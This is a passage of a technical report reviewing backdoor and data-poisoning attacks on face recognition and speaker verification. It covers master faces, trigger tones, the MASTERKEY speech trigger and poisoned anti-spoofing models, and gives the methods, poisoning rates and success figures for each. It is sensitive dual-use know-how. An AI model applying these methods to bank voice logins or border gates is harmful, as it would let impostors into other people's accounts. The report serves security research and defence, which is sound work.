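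The bound applies to one embedding. An attacker with several attempts can present different faces, or make their own face produce different embeddings, and each may match a different group. At a threshold of 0.30, ten embeddings could match up to 110 people whose embeddings are perpendicular to one another. Zhai and colleagues do this with voices by playing a series of triggers to each account. A person with several enrolled pictures also gives the attacker several chances if matching any one of them is enough.

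The bound also assumes that every embedding has length 1. FaceNet's example threshold accepts squared distances up to 1.1, and a vector of zeros has a squared distance of 1 from every vector of length 1. If the supplied network skipped the scaling step for the attacker's face and produced a vector near zero, the attacker would match everybody. The operator can prevent this by scaling all embeddings in its own software.

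The most serious gap concerns an attacker who trains the network that produces the embeddings. Suppose that training moves everyone's embedding slightly toward the attacker's, so that person $i$ has the embedding

$$u_i=0.3\,m+0.954\,w_i$$

where the $w_i$ are perpendicular to $m$ and to one another. Each person then has a cosine of 0.30 with the attacker, just enough for a match. Two ordinary people have a cosine of 0.3² = 0.09 with each other, far below the threshold, so the system still tells them apart. Strangers have to become only a little more similar for one face to match them all.

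This is a geometric construction, and a real network might not learn it without losing accuracy. Le Roux and colleagues tested master faces in 2025 on embedding networks trained to keep different people well apart. A defender could also look for the shift by measuring the length of the average enrolled embedding. If one embedding matches everybody at a threshold of 0.30, that average must be at least 0.30 long, whereas it would be close to zero if people were spread evenly in all directions. A clean network may also be somewhat uneven, so the length would be suspicious only in comparison with similar clean networks.

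### Faces that match many people without a backdoor

Some faces match many people even in a network that nobody has tampered with. Researchers often call these master faces also, but the older biometric term "wolf", meaning a person who easily passes as others, avoids confusion with the backdoor.

The usual search for a wolf face begins with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. A program tries many lists, counts how many people in a face collection each generated face matches, and keeps adjusting the best lists. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) ran this search on several networks and datasets. They suspect that wolf faces come from dense areas of the embedding space, where many people's embeddings lie close together. This fits the bound, which weakens as the cosines between people's embeddings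 rise. In simulated attacks in front of a camera, the faces generally still matched many people.

According to Terhörst and colleagues, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf found in 2021 that a single wolf face could match 17% to 22% of people not used in the search, at a false match rate of 0.1%. In an evenly filled 512-dimensional space, a threshold of 0.30 would let one face match only about 2% of people. The networks they tested dated from 2009 to 2017 and presumably placed the faces of some kinds of people close together. The generated faces were mostly very old or very young, which also suggests this clustering.

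Terhörst and colleagues then tested both groups' published wolf faces on their six newer networks, all of which used cosine similarity. At the same false match rate, the faces matched only 0.01% to 0.31% of people, and their scores were similar to those of ordinary strangers. The results were no better on LFW, although both searches had used large parts of that dataset.

They also considered a network that separates everyone perfectly, so that no two people match each other. They computed the best possible arrangements for 3 to 10 dimensions, extrapolated to higher dimensions, and concluded that even an ideal wolf face would match a negligible share of all the people such a space can hold. But the space can hold vastly more people than exist, so that share is a poor guide to the danger for a particular gallery. With 512 dimensions and a threshold distance of 1.18, their fitted formula still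 allows one face to match more than four million people, if all of them lie around it. The researchers warn that the extrapolation gives only rough magnitudes. Ordinary training does not gather people around one face in this way, but an attacker who controls the training could try to.

The low match rates on newer networks show that old wolf faces don't transfer to them. Terhörst and colleagues did not run a new search against any of the six networks, so an attacker with a copy of the gate's network might still find a face that matches more people.

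## How are backdoors planted in speaker verification?

Speaker verification systems usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, so they have no learned comparison head where an attacker could hide a master voice. The attacker has to change how the network maps voices to embeddings. A bank that recognises customers by voice over the phone is a natural target, because a caller who could pass as any customer could access many accounts.

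### How GE2E training places voices

Most of the attacks below work on or around one training loss, the generalized end-to-end loss or GE2E. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification*, introduced it at Google. Each training step takes a batch of 64 speakers with ten utterances each. The network turns every utterance into an embedding of length 1, and the average of a speaker's embeddings is that speaker's centroid, which plays the part of an enrolled template. The loss then scores each embedding $e$ against every centroid $c_k$ in the batch:

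$$S_k=w\cos(e,c_k)+b$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ along with the network, starting from 10 and −5. If the utterance belongs to speaker $j$, its loss is

$$L(e)=-S_j+\log\sum_{k}\exp(S_k)$$

The first term moves the utterance toward its own speaker's centroid, and the second moves it away from the others. In a batch of three speakers, an utterance with a cosine of 0.9 to its own speaker's centroid and 0.3 and 0.1 to the other two has scores of 4, −2 and −4, and the loss is only 0.003. If the cosines were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.33, mostly because of the other speaker's centroid at 0.4. When the method scores an utterance against its own speaker, it leaves that utterance out of the centroid, since otherwise it would partly be comparing the utterance with itself.

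On speech with no fixed wording, GE2E had an equal error rate of 3.55%. The group's earlier loss, TE2E, which compares one utterance with one speaker's centroid at a time, had a rate of 4.13%.

### One trigger for everybody

Zhai and colleagues adapted BadNets by giving every training speaker the same trigger, a quiet single-frequency tone 45 decibels below the loudest stretch of speech. They used a poisoning rate of 15%.

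GE2E gives the network no reason to place such a tone close to all the speakers. Suppose the tone appears equally often under the name of each of the $N$ speakers in a batch, and let $S_k$ be its score against speaker $k$. Its average loss over those $N$ labels is

$$\bar L=-\frac1N\sum_k S_k+\log\sum_k\exp(S_k)\;\ge\;\log N$$

The average reaches this minimum, 4.16 for 64 speakers, whenever all the scores are equal. A tone with a cosine of 0.6 to every speaker therefore gives the same average loss as a tone with a cosine of 0 to every speaker. The loss pushes the network to place the tone equally far from all speakers, but it doesn't affect how far that is. This original calculation leaves out the poisoned recordings' effect on the speakers' centroids. The recordings count toward the centroids and can pull them together, which damages the model.

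The measurements are consistent with this. The two network designs are the d-vector, here a recurrent network, and the x-vector, which pools statistics over the whole recording. In the tables, "EER" means equal error rate.

| Network and data | Clean EER | One tone: EER | One tone: success | Tone per group: EER | Tone per group: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 63.5% |
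| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 21.1% | 99.5% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

On VoxCeleb, the single tone also did serious damage to the x-vector, which still hardly ever accepted it.

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) shows the even split more directly, in a speaker identification experiment that used the same click as the trigger for 20 target speakers. The model classified the speaker as the intended target in 5.08% of cases on average, almost exactly one in twenty, and as one of the other targets in 94.71%. With a separate click for each target, the average for the intended target rose to 75.40%.

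### A trigger for each group of speakers

Zhai and colleagues therefore gave up on a single trigger. Their clustering attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs all the training speech through a clean, pre-trained network and averages the embeddings of each speaker.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the speakers into 20 groups of similar voices.
3. The attacker inserts a tone into 15% of each group's training speech, with a different frequency for each group.
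4. Once the bank has trained its network and enrolled its customers, the attacker claims to be one of them and plays the 20 tones in turn.

Each trigger tone has to lie near only one group of voices, which were already close together. A new customer will probably resemble one of the groups. Using several triggers also helps because a single embedding can match only a limited number of well-separated people. The attacker needs access to the whole training set, but doesn't need to control the training or know anything about the customers.

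The attack opened between 45.0% and 63.5% of accounts (last column of the table). Zhai and colleagues regard the loss of accuracy as negligible, which is fair for the d-vector. But the x-vector's error rate on VoxCeleb rose from 11.3% to 15.7%, which a buyer with a clean model for comparison would notice. In further tests on TIMIT, using more groups or louder tones raised the success rate and barely changed ordinary errors, while a higher poisoning rate raised both.

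### What twenty attempts are worth

These success rates count an account as open if any one of the 20 tones passes. If each tone had the same chance $q$ of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tones passes would be

$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

With $n=20$, a $q$ of 4.9% gives the attack a success rate of 63.5%, the highest in the table. If the bank blocks a caller after three failures, the same $q$ gives a success rate of 14%.

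The tones are probably not independent, since each is meant for a different group of voices. At the opposite extreme, if exactly one of the 20 tones opened each vulnerable account, an attacker with three attempts who didn't know which one would succeed 9.5% of the time (3/20 × 63.5%).

An attacker could also be accepted without using a backdoor. The poisoned d-vector network has an equal error rate of 5.3% on TIMIT, so an ordinary stranger passes about one time in 19. If their chances are independent, 20 strangers trying one after another would get at least one acceptance in about 66% of cases. On VoxCeleb, where the error rate is 13.0%, six strangers would have a 57% chance of at least one acceptance, compared with the 52.0% that the attack reached with 20 tones.

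The backdoor is real, because a clean d-vector network accepted the tones for only 2.5% of enrolments on TIMIT and 4.0% on VoxCeleb. But at these error rates, it gives an attacker no advantage over having ordinary impostors try one after another. It would be more useful against a system with a much stricter threshold, but Zhai and colleagues did not test one.

### One voice for every account

An attacker who trains the network can also change the loss. In *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) made one person's voice match every enrolled speaker without adding a tone, the voice equivalent of a master face. They compared two ways of including the attacker's speech in GE2E training.

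In some batches, the Inner method replaces an utterance from each of several speakers with one from the attacker, then trains with the ordinary loss. The attacker's voice is therefore labeled as Anna, Ben and other speakers. This causes the same problem as the single tone, because the loss pulls the voice toward Anna under one label while pushing it away from Ben.

The Outer method first trains a clean network to obtain normal centroids. It then retrains the network, inserting the attacker's utterances into selected batches and adding the term

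$$-\sum_{l=1}^{N}S_{l,l}$$

to the loss, where $S_{l,l}$ is the score of the attacker's utterance $x_l$ against the centroid of speaker $l$. Nothing in this term pushes the attacker away from anybody. With 64 speakers and $w=10$, raising the attacker's cosine with everyone from 0 to 0.6 lowers the added term by 384. Under the Inner method, the same change would leave the average loss for the attacker's utterances at its minimum of 4.16.

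Zhao and colleagues also varied which of the attacker's utterances they used. RandN picks $N$ utterances at random each time, so that any recording of the attacker should work. FixedN uses the same $N$ utterances throughout, and CopyN uses $N$ copies of a single utterance.

| Variant | TIMIT: EER | TIMIT: success | VoxCeleb: EER | VoxCeleb: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandN, Inner | 5.6% | 36.1% | 14.9% | 22.1% |
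| FixedN, Inner | 5.6% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| CopyN, Inner | 5.6% | 10.2% | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| RandN, Outer | 4.6% | 91.0% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| FixedN, Outer | 4.5% | 92.0% | 14.4% | 87.4% |
| CopyN, Outer | 4.8% | 87.8% | 14.3% | 83.1% |

The Outer method works far better with every choice of utterances, and it also worked at a poisoning rate of 1%. RandN needed more poisoned batches than the other two choices because the network has to learn a voice, not just a few recordings.

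Here too, an attack counted as successful if any of ten queries passed. But CopyN's ten queries are the same recording and should get the same score, so its figures are effectively single-attempt rates. With CopyN, the Outer method succeeded 87.8% of the time on TIMIT and 83.1% on VoxCeleb, so it clearly does much more than exploit repeated attempts. The Inner method may do very little, since with CopyN it succeeded 16.2% of the time on VoxCeleb, about as often as an ordinary stranger would pass at an error rate of 15.3%.

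Zhao and colleagues tested the attack with the same utterances they used in training, so it is unknown how well a new recording of the attacker would work. The master-face experiments, by contrast, used new photos from different cameras. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with a clean model is also loose, because they copied the clean figures from Zhai and colleagues, who trained on 500 VoxCeleb speakers instead of 1,000 and measured how often a clean network accepts tones rather than the attacker's voice.

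Even so, this is evidence that a network whose embeddings are compared by cosine similarity can learn to match one person with nearly everybody while its ordinary error rate changes little. The results do not include the threshold, so it is unclear whether the attack would work at the low false acceptance rates a bank would want.

### A trigger that sounds like speech

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, returned to the harder case in which the attacker supplies only data. (They are not the group behind the Master Key attack on faces.) They list HSBC and Chase among the banks that authenticated callers by voice in 2022. They estimate that each tone lasts six seconds, so playing 20 would take two minutes, which is too long for a call to such a bank. The MASTERKEY trigger is a single spoken sentence of about three seconds.

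They first checked what happens to a single tone, and found that the poisoned network placed it next to one speaker and far from the rest. Their remedy was to choose a trigger that already lies between all the speakers before the poisoning begins:

1. The attacker runs a large public collection of speech through a substitute network, since the bank's own network is unknown, and computes a centroid $c_j$ for each speaker.
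2. They look for the embedding $e_p$ with the smallest average distance $\lVert e_p-c_j\rVert$ to these centroids, in other words a voice close to the average of all voices.
3. A speech generator produces a recording that combines this embedding with the words of an ordinary sentence.
4. The attacker adds the recording to the training speech of every speaker, under that speaker's name. At a poisoning rate of 15%, a speaker with 100 seconds of audio gets 15 seconds of it.

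A central trigger has less distance to cover to reach any given speaker, and it pulls each speaker's centroid less far out of place.

For attacks by telephone, the poisoned data contain a degraded version of the trigger, with added noise, coarser sound levels, and only the frequencies that a phone line carries (300 to 3,400 Hz). During the attack, the caller plays the clean trigger, and the phone line degrades it.

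Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned six pre-trained networks on poisoned data in various ways, producing 53 poisoned models. They enrolled 310 people in each model, none of whose speech was used in training or poisoning. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.75 as a match. The table shows the results of fine-tuning with TE2E and with an ordinary classification loss, at a 15% poisoning rate and with the trigger fed directly into the system as a digital file.

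| Network | Clean: accepts trigger | TE2E: success | Classification: success | Clean: EER | TE2E: EER | Classification: EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.75% | 5.67% | 10.6% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% | 9.37% | 8.46% | 11.2% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% | 5.56% | 9.63% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 6.37% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 16.6% |
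| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 7.83% | 6.8% | 9.1% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of 100% at this poisoning rate, but only three of these 12 models reached it. Two clean networks already accepted the trigger for more than half of the speakers, which is possible only if those speakers' embeddings lie close together. In these networks the trigger acts much like a wolf face, and poisoning explains only part of the attack's success. For ECAPA, poisoning raised the success rate by 15.5 percentage points with one loss and 6.6 with the other, while the error rate on ordinary speech roughly doubled.

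Results at low poisoning rates also need to be compared with each model's acceptance rate before poisoning. At 1% poisoning, ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted the trigger for about 40% of speakers, compared with less than 5% before poisoning, so the backdoor was working. VGG-M's acceptance rate never fell below 43%, but that is no better than its 52.2% before poisoning. The D-Vector network's acceptance rate dropped from 100% to zero once the poisoning rate fell below 9%, and also when fewer than three quarters of the speakers had poisoned recordings. An attacker who contributes a few speakers to a large collection would therefore fail to plant a backdoor in this network.

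The attack also succeeds against more accounts when the poisoned data includes more speakers. In a test that poisoned TIMIT speech and attacked all 921 LibriSpeech speakers, poisoning 100 speakers gave access to 201 accounts, 300 gave access to 862, and 400 gave access to all of them. The wording of the trigger sentence had little effect. Five different sentences had success rates between 98.4% and 100% on the D-Vector network, and a model poisoned with one sentence also accepted others in the same artificial voice.

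The researchers tested the attack over the air by playing the trigger through a loudspeaker and recording it with an iPhone at distances from 20 centimetres to one metre. Most success rates on four poisoned models were above 80% and fell little with distance. The researchers had no access to a real telephone service, so for the telephone test they called a second phone and gave the sound it received to the verification model. The paper gives two success rates for this test, about 80% across all six networks in one place and an average of over 60% in another. The attack was much less effective when the poisoned data did not include the simulated phone line.

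*MASTERKEY* also presents results as a reproduction of the clustering attack, but they add little. The TIMIT figures are identical to those of Zhai and colleagues, and the LibriSpeech figures are identical to the ones they reported for VoxCeleb.

### Tests on larger data and newer attacks

The clustering attack assumes that a new customer will sound like some group of training speakers. Adding training speakers provides more potential matches, but it also teaches the network to keep voices further apart. In the 2025 study of click triggers, the attack failed on VoxCeleb2, with 5,994 training speakers and a more accurate network. The study gives no figures for this attempt.

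It then tested the case most favourable to the attacker, a "group" of one enrolled victim and the most similar training speaker. It used each of 20 clicks to poison recordings of up to 250 speakers, which it relabelled as the target. When the targets were fixed in advance, their cosine similarities with the best available victims ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and the attack mostly succeeded less than 20% of the time. With the 20 most similar pairs in the whole dataset, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against several victims with a cosine above 0.80, but failed against some others who were just as similar. For most enrolled people, the nearest training speaker had a cosine of only 0.50 to 0.70, so the backdoor would put few customers at risk. The equal error rate stayed close to its clean value of 2.38%, so a buyer would not notice the backdoor.

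In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the clustering attack's public code on TIMIT with a d-vector network to test a detector, but they did not report a new success rate for the attack. No one seems to have independently retested the universal-identity attack or MASTERKEY on a large, modern verification system.

Much recent work on voice backdoors concerns closed-set identification rather than verification. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that shifts the timing of different frequencies in a recording but leaves their strength unchanged, so the speech sounds almost normal. Across three networks and two datasets, the models identified the filtered speech as the target speaker in 97% of cases on average. All 251 speakers in each test were in the training data, so the attacker could relabel filtered recordings with the target's name. This is impossible when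 the target enrols after training, as a new bank customer would.

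## Do triggers carried on the face work in a complete recognition system?

Triggers the attacker wears, such as glasses, a sticker or a temporary tattoo, often succeed nearly every time in tests of a single network. A complete system has several more steps between the camera and the comparison, and in the first study of complete systems, a small patch succeeded only about one time in five.

### How a trigger moves an embedding

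That study is by Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*. Their networks learned with large-margin losses, which are common in face recognition. During training, such a network has an extra layer with one vector $W_k$ of length 1 for each person $k$ in the training data. Let $\theta_k$ be the angle between a photo's embedding and $W_k$. In ArcFace, one of these losses, a photo labelled as person $y$ contributes

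$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

where the scale $s$ and the margin $m$ are fixed numbers. Training turns each embedding toward its own person's vector and away from the others, and the margin demands more separation than a correct label alone would need. The developer then discards the extra layer and keeps the network that produces the embeddings.

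With the BadNets recipe, an attacker adds a sticker to training photos of many people and labels them all as one person, say Carla. The loss then pulls every face with the sticker toward Carla's vector. Because the sticker is the only thing these different faces share, the network learns to respond to it. The network will then also place people it has never seen near Carla's vector when they wear the sticker.

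An attacker can tolerate an imperfect trigger because it doesn't have to move a face's embedding all the way to the centre of the region. Suppose each wearer's embedding has a cosine of $c$ with the centre, and the remaining parts of the embeddings are roughly orthogonal to one another. Two wearers then have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other, so at a threshold of 0.30 they match once $c$ reaches about 0.55. This calculation is original to this report.

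### One impostor or anyone with the trigger

In a one-to-one attack, one impostor wearing the trigger gets an embedding close to one victim's. Both people must appear in the training data and later use the system, so Le Roux and colleagues do not count this as an open-set attack.

In an all-to-one attack, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, as in the enrolment attack of Chen and colleagues, and anyone else who wears it can then get into that account. Neither the insider nor the later impostors need to appear in the training data. Carla, whose label the attacker used, may also be at risk if she enrols, but the study counted only matches between two people who both wear the trigger.

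Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested one-to-one attacks on large face recognition networks. He varied the impostor and victim and measured how the number of photos of each affects the attack's success. He also compared four triggers: a small eyebrow, a large flower, a small white square and a large checkerboard. They differ in size and in how natural they look, but all four are drawn digitally on existing photos, so these experiments do not test physical triggers in front of a camera.

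Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers*, a paper from a 2023 conference, used physical triggers against FaceNet. They poisoned the dataset and then fine-tuned only the last linear layer, on two tasks. One task was to produce correct embeddings for ordinary faces, and the other was to react to faces with the trigger. The model adds the two outputs and scales the sum to length 1. With $g$ and $h$ for the outputs, the embedding is

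$$f(x)=\frac{g(x)+h(x)}{\lVert g(x)+h(x)\rVert}$$

In a toy example, suppose $h$ is zero for ordinary faces, so their embeddings don't change. Ben's normal embedding is (0, 1), and the trigger makes $h$ equal to (3, 0). Their sum is (3, 1), which becomes (0.95, 0.32) when scaled to unit length. This raises Ben's cosine similarity with a victim at (1, 0) from 0 to 0.95.

Pang and colleagues report a success rate of 99% and a loss of accuracy of only 0.001%. On the standard LFW test of 6,000 pairs, one additional error would lower accuracy by 0.017 percentage points, so the reported loss must come from a much larger test, an average, or a fraction written as a percentage. No later study seems to have repeated the attack.

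### Accessories that fooled classifiers

Much of the evidence on real accessories as triggers comes from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of people. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photos with a phone, indoors and outdoors, 2,670 of them with a trigger. They then fine-tuned three pre-trained face networks to name the volunteers. A quarter of the training photos showed a trigger and were labelled with a false name.

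On two of the networks, every trigger except the earrings succeeded at least 95% of the time. On the third, white tape succeeded 81% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives more than 90% for all six triggers. The earrings succeeded 58% to 85% of the time and made the networks less accurate on ordinary photos.

The earrings failed because of where people wear them. Digitally moving them onto the face raised the attack's success rate on one network from 69% to 99%, and moving sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99% to 81%. Face networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, so an object at the edge has little influence on them.

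The attack also worked when the attacker could poison photos of only ten out of 75 people. Sunglasses still succeeded every time, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%. Networks trained on photos with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to the real objects, so the attacker did not need training photos of people wearing them.

Later work on accessory triggers has often tested only classifiers. Raj and colleagues used 500 photos, each with an accessory such as a hat or bow tie superimposed, to poison a training set of 1,595 people. The triggers succeeded 99.19% of the time on average, and the model's accuracy on clean photos was 98.34%.

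Results like these may not carry over to people who enrol after training. Voth and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks designed for classifiers performed poorly in open-set recognition. In additional tests, they trained backdoors through the classification model, but the backdoors were weak and the resulting systems made so many errors on clean faces that people would be unlikely to use them. They proposed a new loss for open-set networks, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, and trained with both physical and digital triggers.

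### All-to-one attacks on large-margin networks

Le Roux and colleagues had far more success with simple relabelling. They took five clean, pre-trained feature extractors, the networks that turn a face into an embedding, and fine-tuned each on poisoned data from a collection of 5.8 million photos of 85,742 people. When 5% of the photos had false labels, two strangers with the trigger matched 100% of the time on all seven test sets. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed close to that of clean networks.

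These results may differ from those of Voth and colleagues partly because the two groups measured different things. Le Roux and colleagues counted an attack as successful when two people wearing the trigger matched each other. Voth and colleagues tested how well the trigger matched its wearer to a particular target person, which is harder if that person's template shows their face without the trigger.

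Clean-label attacks, which put the trigger on genuine photos of one person, worked much less well with a small patch of random colours. Four of the five extractors matched at most 7.3% of wearers on any test set, and the fifth lost accuracy on ordinary faces. A larger, mask-shaped patch still reached 100% on the only extractor the researchers tried it on. A faint wave pattern over the whole face reached 6% to 84% on the four extractors that trained properly.

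When the poisoned photos have false labels, the attack needs very few of them. On one extractor, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time with 0.05% of the training photos poisoned, but at most 4.2% of the time with 0.01% poisoned. The researchers link the drop to having less than one poisoned photo in each training batch of 1,024. That can't fully explain it, because even the 0.05% rate averages only about half a poisoned photo per batch.

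In a collection of this size, 0.05% is roughly 2,900 photos, all under one person's name, while the average person has 68. A limit on photos per person, which Le Roux and colleagues recommend, would therefore make this much harder for an attacker who only supplies data.

### Why the trigger did not produce a master face

Le Roux and colleagues also tried to make one trigger match everybody, which would remove the need for an insider. Their first method put the trigger on photos of many people and shuffled the names. The second kept the correct names and added a term to the loss that pulls each of the $q$ triggered embeddings $e^{\text{po}}_j$ in a batch toward each of the $n$ clean ones $e^{\text{cl}}_i$:

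$$L=L_{\text{face}}+\frac{\lambda}{nq}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\lVert e^{\text{cl}}_i-e^{\text{po}}_j\rVert^2$$

with $\lambda=0.7$. The best success rate they report is 15.2% with the wave pattern and 9.4% with a patch. On the three most accurate extractors, no version exceeded 4.7% on any test set.

Shuffled names cause the same problem as the single tone in speaker verification, because nothing in training moves the triggered face closer to anyone. The measurements for one extractor, IR-SE-50, fit this explanation well. After training with shuffled names and the small patch, it matched a triggered face with an ordinary face in 0.0% of pairs on every test set, and it matched two triggered faces with each other 100% of the time.

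The added loss term only weakly rewards closeness between triggered and clean faces. For embeddings of length 1, raising their average cosine from 0 to 0.3 lowers the term by 0.42, while the same change in the universal-identity attack on voices lowers the added term by 3 for each utterance. One embedding can also match only a limited number of well-separated people, which makes the attack harder. These failures are good evidence against the two methods, but a stronger loss term might work better, as it did for voices.

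### The models in a complete system

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, explain that a system for uncontrolled conditions needs a face detector because lighting and pose vary. The systems in the survivability study process a picture as follows:

1. The detector looks for faces in a picture of 640 × 640 pixels. It outputs a box around each face and the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
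2. The alignment step crops the face and then rotates and scales it so that the eyes always land on the same two points. This step is ordinary software with no trained weights.
3. The anti-spoofing model decides whether the face belongs to a live person or comes from a printed photo or a screen.
4. The extractor computes the embedding of a face that has passed the check, and the matcher compares it with a stored template.

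Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two anti-spoofing models and five extractors into 20 systems, each with at most one backdoored model. Their 15 attack cases pair different triggers with different kinds of attack. The test photos show 256 people.

Two attacks target the detector. In a face generation attack, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a blue-bordered square of coloured noise, to training pictures and labels it with a false bounding box and false facial landmarks. The detector then learns to report a face wherever the pattern appears. The most successful version worked 99.3% of the time.

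A landmark shift attack makes the detector misplace a face's landmarks while leaving the face where it is. The attacker puts a trigger on faces in the training pictures and rotates the recorded landmarks, by 30 degrees according to the main text. The alignment step then tilts faces that carry the trigger instead of straightening them. The attack counts as successful if the predicted landmarks lie closer to the rotated positions than to the true ones. It succeeded up to 99.6% of the time, although one trigger, a faint wave pattern, failed almost completely on one detector.

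Face generation and landmark shift attacks can both cause false matches even if the extractor is clean. In a face generation attack, the enrolled picture and the probe probably match because both crops show the same pattern instead of a person. Landmark shifts produce tilted faces unlike those in the extractor's training data, and the extractor often matches the tilted faces of different people.

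### Which model is the best target?

To measure the effect on the whole system, Le Roux and colleagues multiply the results of three steps. The survival rate is

$$SR=AP\times FAR\times FMR$$

where $AP$ is the detector's average precision on triggered faces, $FAR$ is the share of these faces that pass the anti-spoofing check, and $FMR$ is the share of pairs of different people that match when both carry the trigger. A survival rate of 20% means that an attacker has about one chance in five of passing as an insider who has already enrolled with the trigger.

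The table gives averages over the systems in each test. The anti-spoofing rows use spoofed faces, and the other rows use live ones. The extractor rows show the attack with false labels.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | $AP$ | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, face generation | Patch | 99.9% | 20.4% | 95.3% | 19.4% |
| Detector, face generation | Wave pattern | 98.9% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 74.8% |
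| Detector, landmark shift | Patch | 99.5% | 17.7% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
| Detector, landmark shift | Wave pattern | 97.1% | 49.4% | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Anti-spoofing | Small patch | 99.4% | 57.2% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Anti-spoofing | Glasses | 97.5% | 77.4% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Anti-spoofing | Wave pattern | 96.3% | 94.1% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 99.2% | 20.3% | 97.6% | 19.7% |
| Extractor | Mask-shaped patch | 98.9% | 22.3% | 98.6% | 21.7% |
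| Extractor | Wave pattern | 96.3% | 76.1% | 87.4% | 64.1% |
| None | Enrolment patch | 97.9% | 25.9% | 95.9% | 24.3% |

The wave pattern has all the highest rates, but Le Roux and colleagues consider it hardly usable in real life because it has to cover the whole face. The patches and glasses therefore matter more for real-world attacks.

The main obstacle for a patch is the anti-spoofing check. Clean anti-spoofing models accepted 89.8% of ordinary live faces but only 20.3% of live faces with the small patch. A backdoor in the extractor does not help the attacker pass this check, because the system rejects most of the attacker's pictures before they reach the extractor.

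An attacker may not need to tamper with the extractor. The enrolment patch of Chen and colleagues (last row), which needs an insider but no backdoor, had a slightly higher survival rate than either patch on a backdoored extractor. With the wave pattern, attacking the detector was the best choice in 16 of the 20 systems.

The 36.5% for glasses, apparently the best result for a wearable trigger, depends heavily on a lenient extractor. The backdoor only gets the glasses past the anti-spoofing check. The clean extractor then matches two different people because both have the same glasses over their eyes. With IR-SE-50, which confuses ordinary strangers least often, the match rate for glasses fell to 23.8% in one system and the survival rate to 20.0%. That survival rate was only slightly above the 19.4% for the small patch on a backdoored extractor in the same system.

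All the systems were more lenient than a passport gate should be. Without any trigger, they matched an average of 5.0% of pairs of different people, 50 times the maximum Frontex recommends. A stricter threshold would probably weaken attacks that give all trigger wearers nearly the same embedding less than it would weaken attacks that rely on a clean extractor confusing different people.

The survival rate also does not cover an easier way to use a backdoored anti-spoofing model. An attacker could hold up a printed photo of the victim with the small patch on it. From the table's figures, about 57% of such photos would reach the extractor (99.4% × 57.2%). The extractor is clean and the patch hardly disturbs it, so it would probably recognise the victim. This attack needs no insider, and the victim can have an ordinary template. Le Roux and colleagues did not test it because they counted only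 matches between different people.

### Poisoning the anti-spoofing check

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) presents an attack designed for this kind of impersonation. The attack makes the anti-spoofing model accept one particular spoofed face, such as a certain person's photo on a phone screen, and needs no visible patch or false labels.

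The attacker chooses a spoofed picture that the anti-spoofing model should later accept as live. A second network then hides features of that picture in photos of live people. Part of its training loss keeps each altered photo similar to the original, and another part moves the photo's face-recognition features toward those of the spoofed picture and away from those of the original. The attacker replaces some of the live photos in the training data with these altered ones, which are still correctly labeled "live". The anti-spoofing model learns to associate the hidden features with live faces, so it accepts the spoofed picture.

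Iwamatsu and colleagues tested two anti-spoofing models, STDN and PatchNet, on two video collections, SiW (165 subjects) and OULU-NPU (55 subjects). They always took the trigger picture from the collection not used for the test. The error in the table is the average of the error rates on live and spoofed faces. The poisoning rate is presumably the share of live photos they replaced.

| Data and model | Poisoning rate | Error before | Error after | Attack success |
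|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN (trained on prints, tested on screens) | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet (new expressions and poses) | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet (new cameras) | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

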